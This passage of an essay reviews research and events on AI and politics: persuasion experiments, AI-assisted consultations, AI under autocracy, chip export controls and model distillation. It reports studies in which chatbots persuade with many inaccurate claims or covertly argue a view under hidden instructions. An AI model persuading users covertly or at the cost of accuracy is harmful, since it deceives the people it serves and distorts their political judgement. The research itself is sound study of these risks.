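But the more persuasive set-ups were generally less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model optimised for persuasion in every way they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points. They estimate that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

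Models seem to persuade by making many claims, about 22 per conversation in the most persuasive set-ups, and to get more of them wrong as they go. Lying itself does not appear to help, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information. But a voter can't check 22 claims in a nine-minute chat, so the effect on a well-meaning citizen may be much the same as if the model had lied.

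Any campaign or foreign government could have this power too, not only the leading companies. When the researchers had a small open-weight model pick the best of 12 possible replies each time, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o.

In 2026, several of the same researchers tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Much of the AI's advantage therefore comes from how much it writes, and a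 word limit on debates would remove that advantage.

In all these experiments, people were paid to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

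The hidden arguments failed mainly because the chatbot had few chances to make them. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics, 40% of participants never saw the chatbot mention basic income. This is good evidence against the idea that a company could secretly change a country's politics through chats about everyday tasks.

It is weaker evidence about elections, when voters raise the subject themselves. Free Systems cites a New York Times report on Americans who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them in. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to that case in an earlier part of the same study. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half of them the chatbot had hidden instructions to be positive about social media. Views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained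 three weeks later. A biased chatbot would probably do the most damage when people come to it for neutral advice.

### From agreement to a decision

Taiwan has the best-known case of an AI-assisted consultation that changed regulations. In 2015 vTaiwan, a volunteer-run project with government support, used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber. Participants split into supporters of Uber and supporters of taxis, but both groups wanted safe, insured rides and better service from the taxi industry. Officials brought these points of agreement to a public meeting with Uber and the taxi companies. In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that could take bookings by app and did not have to be yellow.

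Taiwan acted faster in 2024, when fake celebrity endorsements were spreading in online adverts. That March, the digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly chosen citizens, who discussed the problem in small online groups with an automated moderator. The participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses from scams. By July the legislature had passed a law requiring both. Few people defend scam adverts, so a similar law might well have passed without the consultation.

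France's "great national debate" of 2019 is harder to classify. President Macron launched it in response to the yellow vest protests, and consultants used language-analysis software to sort nearly two million online contributions. He then cut income tax by about €5 billion a year, but months of protest had already given him a strong reason to do so. Many protesters also wanted him to bring back the wealth tax, but he had ruled that out before the debate began, so support for it in the contributions would not have changed his decision.

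Other consultations ended with a report. Austria's citizens' climate council of 2022 used Polis to hear from several thousand people beyond its own members. The council called for a constitutional right to climate protection, which the parliament at the time did not adopt. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's next 25 years, and Google's AI helped summarise the results. More than 2,000 ideas won at least 80% support. A county can't pursue that many at once, so the choice among them was left to officials and the people who lobby them.

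These are a few well-known cases, not a representative sample. Still, agreement seems to have had the most effect where officials were already looking for a solution and no powerful group was determined to block it. In each case, AI made it possible to hear from far more people, but it gave them no way to force anyone to act.

### A test with real money

Many cities, including Paris, let residents vote on how to spend a small part of the budget, and such a city could run a proper trial of AI mediators. A city with 60 districts could give 20 of them an AI mediator, 20 a trained human mediator and 20 only the usual public meetings. In half the districts in each group, the council would promise beforehand to fund whatever the residents agreed on, up to a fixed sum. Officials in every district would first write a sealed plan for how they would spend the money themselves.

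A month later, researchers would quiz residents on the local budget and the main proposals to see whether the AI had informed them better than the meetings had. They would also show people the strongest case against the project they had endorsed and ask whether they still wanted it. If support collapsed in the districts with AI but held up in those with human mediators, the AI would have collected signatures without finding much agreement.

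Comparing actual spending with the sealed plans would show how much power residents had gained. If spending changed only where the council had promised to obey, the promise would matter more than the technology. The city should also run the same residents' opinions through a second company's model. If one model led to a playground and the other to a car park, the AI's supplier would be making part of the decision.

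## Does free information backed by AI weaken autocrats?

People who live under a dictator usually can't vote him out, so they have to protest together, and whoever goes first takes the greatest risk. In 2024 Amodei hoped that AI would help them, because he thought that uncensored information undermines dictators and that better lives make people want democracy. By January 2026 he was arguing that AI could make dictators almost impossible to remove. Researchers have tested parts of both arguments, mostly using technology older than today's AI.

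### Why hated governments look safe

In September 1977 the CIA judged that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this case to explain why revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many there are.

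In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x*, from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and expects the opposition to have a share *S* of public support. The person compares two sums:

- supporting the government in public is worth *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*);
- supporting the opposition in public is worth *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*).

The first term in each sum is the social reward for joining that side, which grows as more people join. The second is the value of being honest about one's views. Nobody in the model protests in order to change the government, because one person makes almost no difference.

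In the simplest version, the reward for joining a side equals the share of people on it, and honesty is worth *x* in opposition and 1 − *x* on the government's side. A person then joins the opposition when *S* is greater than 1 − *x*. Suppose everyone dislikes the government, with an *x* of 0.7. If they expect only 10% of people to oppose it openly, none of them will join, but if they expect 31%, they all will. News of a corrupt minister might raise everyone's *x* to 0.8, but still nobody would join if they expected only 10% to do so.

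Common knowledge matters because each person's decision depends on what they expect others to do, and those others are making the same guess. Chinese censors act as if they know this. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the censors leave up much criticism of the government and concentrate on removing posts that could spur collective action.

### Ten people and one arrest

The sociologist Mark Granovetter simplified the problem further in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0 through 9. The person with a threshold of 0 goes to the square alone, the person with a threshold of 1 joins her, and the rest follow in order until all ten are there.

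Now suppose the second person wants to see two people there instead of one before joining. The first protester stays alone in the square, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general rule that everyone joins only if, for every number *L* from zero to one less than the group's size, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or lower. In this group, only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, and the rule requires at least two, so the protest stops at one person.

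An AI adviser might persuade the second person that she has a safe way home, which would bring her threshold back down to 1. It could also collect secret pledges of the form "I will go if at least two others do" and announce the protest only once it had enough, so that all ten could arrive together. But surveillance can undo this very easily, as the table shows.

| What happens | Thresholds | How many protest |
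|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
| The second person becomes more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 |
| The cautious group makes secret pledges | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
| Police detain one of the original ten at random | One number missing | 4.5 on average |
| Police detain the first mover | 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 0 |

Pledges would not help the group after the first mover's arrest. The most cautious person wants nine companions and can now have only eight, so she drops out. That leaves too few for the next most cautious person, and so on until everyone has dropped out.

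A group in which all ten people had a threshold of 5 would be much harder to stop. Nobody would go first, but pledges would bring out all ten, and the police would have to detain five of them to prevent the protest. An AI adviser is therefore most useful where discontent is widespread and nobody is especially brave, while surveillance works best where a protest depends on a few bold people. In either case, the dissidents have to trust the adviser, because the police could run their own pledge app and arrest everyone who signed up.

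The example exaggerates how fragile protests are. When Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act against their own thresholds, about 3% of the time in one version, small gaps in the group's thresholds mattered much less, because someone might join on impulse and prompt others to follow. A government that relied on arresting the first people to protest would have to keep finding new ones.

Learning that a protest will be large may also discourage people from joining it. In 2016 Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues told some Hong Kong students how many of their fellow students planned to join the annual 1 July democracy march. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt the march could do without them. The authorities still tolerated that march, so safety in numbers probably mattered less than it would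 in Tehran. Even so, an AI that truthfully reported a large turnout might sometimes lead fewer people to attend.

### A free way past the censors

Amodei says that information undermines dictators where they can't censor it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested the effect of removing censorship alone. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random subset 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable tool for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

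Some students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign news sites and then through four quizzes. The quizzes paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

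They also came to know more about events that Chinese media had censored, trust the government less, expect the economy to do worse and be more likely to want political change. But they were no more likely to protest, and they were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, which would take some of the best-informed critics out of the country.

Many of the students distrusted the government before the experiment began. When Chen and Yang asked directly, 68.9% said they did not trust the central government. Other students reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their individual answers, and the estimate was 69.7%. The students were evidently willing to tell a researcher in private. In Kuran's account, a government stays safe because people don't tell one another that they distrust it.

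The information did not spread far by itself either. A student was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if her roommate read foreign news and knew about it. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people had free access to the open internet. But if every student also received the encouragement, the news would reach the whole student population.

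That second calculation gives Amodei some support. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", and an AI assistant could do this constantly. A student who asked it about her asthma might learn that local officials had hidden pollution readings. But such openings may be rare. In the American experiment, a covertly persuasive chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up its subject.

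### What mobile internet did to governments

Evidence from many more countries fits Amodei's condition about censorship quite well. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of mobile broadband between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as people gained access, but only where the internet was uncensored. The drop was larger where the government censored newspapers and television, presumably because people there had more to find out.

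Free information weakened elected governments as well. In Europe, Guriev and colleagues found that incumbent parties lost votes and anti-establishment populists gained them, while other opposition parties were unaffected. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval of the government rose. The internet seems to have exposed bad government of every kind, which helps accountability but doesn't particularly favour democracy.

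A drop in approval also may not remove an autocrat. A president whose approval falls from 60% to 50% may lose an election, but a dictator can stay in power. Even if citizens overthrow an autocrat, they may not end up governing themselves. Kuran warns that the new rulers remember how quickly support for the old ones collapsed, so they often repress people who fought beside them.

### Does money bring democracy?

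Amodei also hopes that better lives will promote democracy, which is an old idea. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies, and many scholars concluded that economic growth would turn dictatorships into democracies.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared challenged this in *Income and Democracy* (2008). The trouble with comparing Sweden and Chad is that they differ in far more than income. The four economists instead compared each country with itself over time, roughly as follows:

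democracy now = *a* × democracy before + *b* × income before + country effect + period effect + error

The country effect accounts for everything about a country that stays fixed, such as its colonial history. *b* is clearly positive without the country effect but close to zero once it is included, so countries that grew faster did not become more democratic than others. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that events centuries ago set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy and others on a path to neither.

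This finding undermines the simple version of the older view, but income may still matter at particular moments. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that wealth did little to create democracies but helped existing ones survive. Daniel Treisman found that richer dictatorships were more likely to become democracies in the years after a dictator left office. That would mean growth has a delayed effect, which appears only after the dictator leaves.

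The source of the money may matter more than the amount. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through the work of millions of people who could strike and whose taxes the government needed. Gulf monarchies grew rich from oil, which needs few workers. If AI produced the 20% annual growth of Amodei's dream scenario mainly through state-controlled data centres, the economy might be closer to Kuwait's than to South Korea's.

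### Police who buy AI

The best evidence against the idea that free information backed by AI weakens autocrats comes from Chinese police forces. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched local records of unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local police bought more of this AI, and more high-resolution cameras, in the quarter after unrest.

Finding out whether the AI worked was harder, because places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a storm can affect whether people protest locally, and the police have no control over the weather. They tested whether weather that normally led to unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

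An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. AI that other government departments had bought made no clear difference, so the result doesn't simply reflect well-run cities buying modern software.

The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They studied facial-recognition cameras, which can identify a protester only once she is in view. Amodei fears a system that reads everyone's messages and lists the people who disagree with the government, even if they have never said so. In the example of ten people, the police would identify the first mover before she left home. In Kuran's terms, the ruler would know everyone's *x*, while citizens would still have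 to guess one another's.

A clever ruler might use free information to fix problems before people protest, without arresting anyone. Chen and Yang cite research arguing that the Chinese government already lets some sensitive information circulate so that it can deal with discontent early. With better AI, officials could clean up a village's polluted water supply before the villagers marched about it. The villagers would be better governed but would have even less chance to discover that they could act together.

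The companies benefited too. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, AI firms were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and their chance of starting to export had tripled. Spending on repression was helping to fund innovation, so Amodei's strategy of holding back Chinese AI would have to overcome a domestic market that grows when people protest.

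### Tools on both sides in 2026

Dictators have also learned to censor AI. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked a range of models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Censorship is harder to notice when a model answers smoothly but leaves out the massacre in Tiananmen Square, because the user has no refusal to signal that something is missing.

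Open-weight models make this kind of censorship easier to undo. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, released a few weeks earlier, that it had retrained to answer the forbidden questions. That August, OpenAI released an open-weight model that can run on a good laptop. A dissident could use such a model offline, and no company would see her questions. But she would first have to get a copy, and China has blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, since 2023. Her copy would also have no information about recent events, such as that morning's arrests, unless someone supplied it.

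For security reasons, Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. The AI "in everyone's pocket" would therefore have to come from someone else in the countries where Amodei most wants people to have it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, but some people there have gained access. In 2025 the company banned accounts, apparently of Chinese origin, whose users had asked for help with software to monitor social media for protests.

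A government can also turn off the network. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. In January 2026 Iran cut off nearly all internet access during nationwide protests while its security forces killed thousands of people. Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled satellite terminals, which the authorities jammed and hunted for. People who are cut off can't get advice from an online AI, however good it is, and those who run a model on their own phone still can't use it to find out how many people are in the next street.

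Shutdowns do not always work. Bangladesh cut off the internet in July 2024 to stop student protests, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country less than three weeks later. A blackout harms shopkeepers and banks as well as protesters, and the whole population learns from it that something serious is happening.

Democracies have been unreliable suppliers of tools for getting around censorship. The US government finances the Open Technology Fund, which supports many of the tools people use to reach blocked sites. In March 2025, five months after Amodei proposed that democracies provide channels dictators can't block, the agency that oversees the fund cancelled its grant. The fund sued and the agency withdrew the cancellation, but the fund had to return to court to get its money. Radio Free Asia, which the same agency finances, stopped producing news that October. These programmes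 cost very little by the AI industry's standards, so the obstacle was political will.

### When soldiers refuse

Hasina fell partly because the army would not go on shooting. Her generals told her that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and she left the next day. Amodei makes a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He argues that an AI-enabled dictatorship would not have those limits, and imagines armed drones following every citizen, with only a handful of people in command.

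Replacing soldiers and police with machines could make a popular uprising much weaker. Kuran's model gives people different weights, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. Suppose soldiers and police have 60% of the total weight and everyone else has 40%. If the whole population turns against the ruler and the soldiers and police join in, the opposition has 100%. If machines have taken over that 60%, the same unanimous population has only 40%. Even if an AI adviser let all citizens know that the others also opposed the ruler, and they filled every square in the country, the opposition could still lose.

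Human enforcers are a weaker protection than the argument suggests. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government imprisoned him and found other commanders. Iran's forces obeyed orders in January 2026. The possibility of refusal did not protect the victims in either case, so replacing the enforcers with AI would not have removed a working safeguard.

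Machines also need people to build, repair and direct them. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, but a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. A technician who can ground ten thousand drones has far more power than a lieutenant, so a dictator would have to worry about her loyalty, and perhaps about the AI's. But he would have only a few technicians to watch and pay well, and they might never have to face a protester.

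One of Amodei's own arguments also counts against his plan. He points out that even if rival powers balanced one another, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. A democratic lead in AI might stop China from conquering its neighbours without making it easier for Chinese citizens to change their government.

### Could autocracy go the way of feudalism?

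In the same essay, Amodei suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism, in his view, could not survive industrialisation. Powerful AI could likewise lead people to conclude that democracy is the only acceptable form of government "if humanity is to have a good future". He is arguing that autocracy with powerful AI would be so terrible that the world should refuse to tolerate it, not predicting that dictatorships will fall. He would also like to treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

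The comparison works less well as history. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England before the country had any factories. Russia kept it until 1861 and abolished it partly because defeat in the Crimean War had shown how far the country had fallen behind. Feudal states had to change because they were weak, whereas the findings of Beraja and colleagues point to the danger of an autocracy that becomes more innovative as it becomes more repressive. Industry also gave twentieth-century dictators railways, radio and mass-produced weapons, which several of them used to control people more thoroughly than any feudal lord could.

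### Which effect is stronger?

On present evidence, AI helps established autocrats more than their opponents, at least in countries where the state is competent and already controls the internet. The police in China can buy facial recognition and start using it within months. Their opponents need access to information, the curiosity to seek it out and trust in one another, and most of the students in Beijing lacked that curiosity until someone paid them. Weaker autocrats who can't censor the internet have more to fear. Amodei could fairly reply that nobody has yet tried his 2024 plan, in which democracies would have much better AI than the dictators and use it to keep information flowing.

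A study that combined the methods of Guriev and Beraja could answer much of this question. Researchers would track how many people in each district could use an uncensored AI assistant and how much AI the police there had. They would then compare how the districts responded to the same shock, such as a national rise in fuel prices. They would also survey people anonymously about what they thought of the government and what they believed their neighbours thought.

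If Amodei's 2024 hope is right, people with the assistant should guess their neighbours' views more accurately, and protests should be larger even where the police are well equipped. If the assistant changed private opinions but protests still shrank wherever the police had AI, his 2026 fear would look better founded. The researchers would have to keep their data from the government, because the police would want to know who distrusts the ruler and expects others to protest too.

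## Have democracies kept their lead, and what has it bought?

Amodei's hopes for people who live under dictators depend on a democratic lead in AI. In December 2026 the best models are still American, but their lead is probably a matter of months, and Anthropic wants one to two years. The entente also assumes that its members will act together and that rivals who fall behind will bargain, and events since October 2024 test both assumptions.

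### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has tightened its export controls, relaxed them and tightened them again. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) give most of the dates:

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration began to require licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China.
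- **January 2025:** In its last days it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers and licensed chip sales accordingly.
- **May 2025:** After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule.
- **December 2025:** President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.
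- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department began to consider applications for such sales case by case.
- **19 November 2026:** A new rule restricted the use of data centres abroad by Chinese companies and formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule.

Trump's decision on the H200 came within a week of a Senate hearing where Anthropic had argued for tighter controls. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) said access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

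Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries of H200s to China were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had apparently already passed the American controls, and the Chinese government was keeping them from Chinese companies.

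Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong are evidence against his argument, because Beijing protected Huawei even when China could have had Nvidia's products. They are also a problem for Amodei's argument, because China's leaders would probably have let the chips in if they thought computing power was about to decide who dominates the world.

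Other chips reached Chinese companies without permission. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the charge is true, this scheme alone diverted servers worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales in its best quarter.

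Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they couldn't buy. Anthropic pointed out in May that American law covered chip sales but not remote access, and cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in Southeast Asian data centres.

The November rule is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

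The rule may not last. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, made a point of saying in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. For now, China can't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips. It can apparently still get licences for the H200, but Nvidia isn't shipping that chip.

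### How far ahead is the United States?

The American advantage looks enormous in chips and modest in models.

| What is measured | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Anthropic, from an analysis of both companies' plans |
| Total computing power for AI | The US has about 9 times as much as China | Parrack |
| Best American models against best Chinese ones, May 2026 | "At least several months" ahead | Anthropic |
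| The same gap, on average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, a research group, in early 2026 |

Anthropic is an interested party, and its figure for Huawei is a limited measure of China's position because it covers only one company's production. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and every chip that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent. This is probably much of the reason why Huawei makes 4% of what Nvidia makes while China as a whole has about a ninth of America's computing power. Huawei's production could also fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's while Huawei was growing, for example if Huawei made 50% more and Nvidia made three times as much.

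Some simple arithmetic shows why a ninefold advantage might be worth only months. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor of *g* each year on both sides. Suppose also that the follower learns the leader's methods immediately. The follower reaches the leader's present position after *t* years, when *g*ᵗ = *R*, so

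*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI's estimates for recent years imply a *g* of about 12, the product of roughly fourfold growth in computing power and threefold growth in efficiency. The table compares that with a much faster rate.

| American advantage (*R*) | Lag if *g* is 12 | Lag if *g* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 11 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 144 times | 24 months | 13 months |

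Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China. In this model, that advantage produces a lead just reaching the low end of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. A two-year lead would require 144 times as much computing power. The real gap may differ because China's developers could be more efficient or slower to learn than the model assumes.

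The second column of results matters for Amodei's argument that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. When AI advances faster, the same advantage in chips translates into a lead of fewer months, even though the leader's models are just as far ahead in capability. If progress has sped up as much as Amodei says, his coalition could keep all of its power over China and still lose much of its time for safety work.

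American companies are adopting Chinese models. In a report that The Record covered in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that both start-ups and large companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this use a security risk and would bar the models from federal contract work. Anthropic had written in May that businesses were still adopting such models more slowly than closed American ones, which may also be true.

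This weakens the "carrot" in Amodei's plan. A government that dislikes the coalition's conditions can download a Chinese model instead, as companies in San Francisco do. It would have little reason to change its politics for a model that is seven months ahead, unless that model could do something it badly needed.

### Copying the leader's answers

In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The company says Chinese developers create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web.

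Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July, calling it a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it, often to make small versions of their own models, but the use of false accounts is harder to defend. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Anthropic has asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are against the law, which suggests the law is currently unclear.

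How much distillation has narrowed the gap is uncertain. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can't easily put a company ahead, because it depends on copying another company's model. But it weakens the premise that the coalition can keep its lead, because the answers a company sells can also be used to train a competitor's model. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, anywhere in the world, but a fraudulent account can hide its owner's identity.

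### Is there a coalition?

Much of the American lead comes from allies. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chip-making machines to China. That agreement, which predates Amodei's essay, is still the best example of the cooperation he wants.

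The closest thing to a new coalition is Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joining later. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies whose people can't vote their rulers out, so this is a coalition of suppliers and investors more than of democracies. In November 2025 the United States also agreed to let state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, requiring them to keep the chips secure but not requiring elections in either country.

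Washington has sometimes treated friendlier countries worse. The Diffusion Rule would have put Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in a lower tier than Germany and France, with limits on how many chips they could buy. The November 2026 rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the stated grounds that chips could end up in China. Brazil and Indonesia are among the world's largest democracies, and Singapore had signed Pax Silica less than a year earlier. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster, so an American company building a data centre in São Paulo may avoid a requirement that applies to its Brazilian competitor.

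Relations with Europe have been worse still. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Vice President Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. When EU leaders met in Dublin in November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua. Europeans would have less reason to spend that much if they planned to rely on an American-led coalition.

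The allies do not seem to have made the kind of agreement Amodei proposed in June for sharing AI's benefits, such as by aligning their rules for approving new drugs. They cooperate on some supplies, under pressure and with exceptions, but they have not adopted a common plan for using a lead.

### What the lead has bought

The clearest gain so far is in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Being ahead by even a few months is a real benefit, though that may be enough time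 for a browser's skilled security team to fix its bugs and still be far too little for a hospital to secure ten-year-old equipment.

Amodei also wanted to use part of a lead for caution, and in November Anthropic began doing so by postponing the training of its next model to January. Its research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can start with better methods. That probably helps explain why Lifland expects the postponement to gain only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

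Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could matter more, because the company would have to wait again with every AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest model from Lifland's group to estimate how long this wait, or the longer one Amodei wants in law, would delay superintelligence. The table compares their results with his.

| Waiting period | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
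|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are also medians from very uncertain forecasts. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car should stop, and he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

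Still, longer waits would soon erode the lead that Amodei argues democracies need. If China is not delayed too, a delay of 126 days, or about four months, would use up more than half of a seven-month lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it.

The lead over China probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision. The company acted alone, and its closest competitors are American. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter now signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic did slow down alone, but so slightly that its decision hardly tests the claim. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

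### Talking to China

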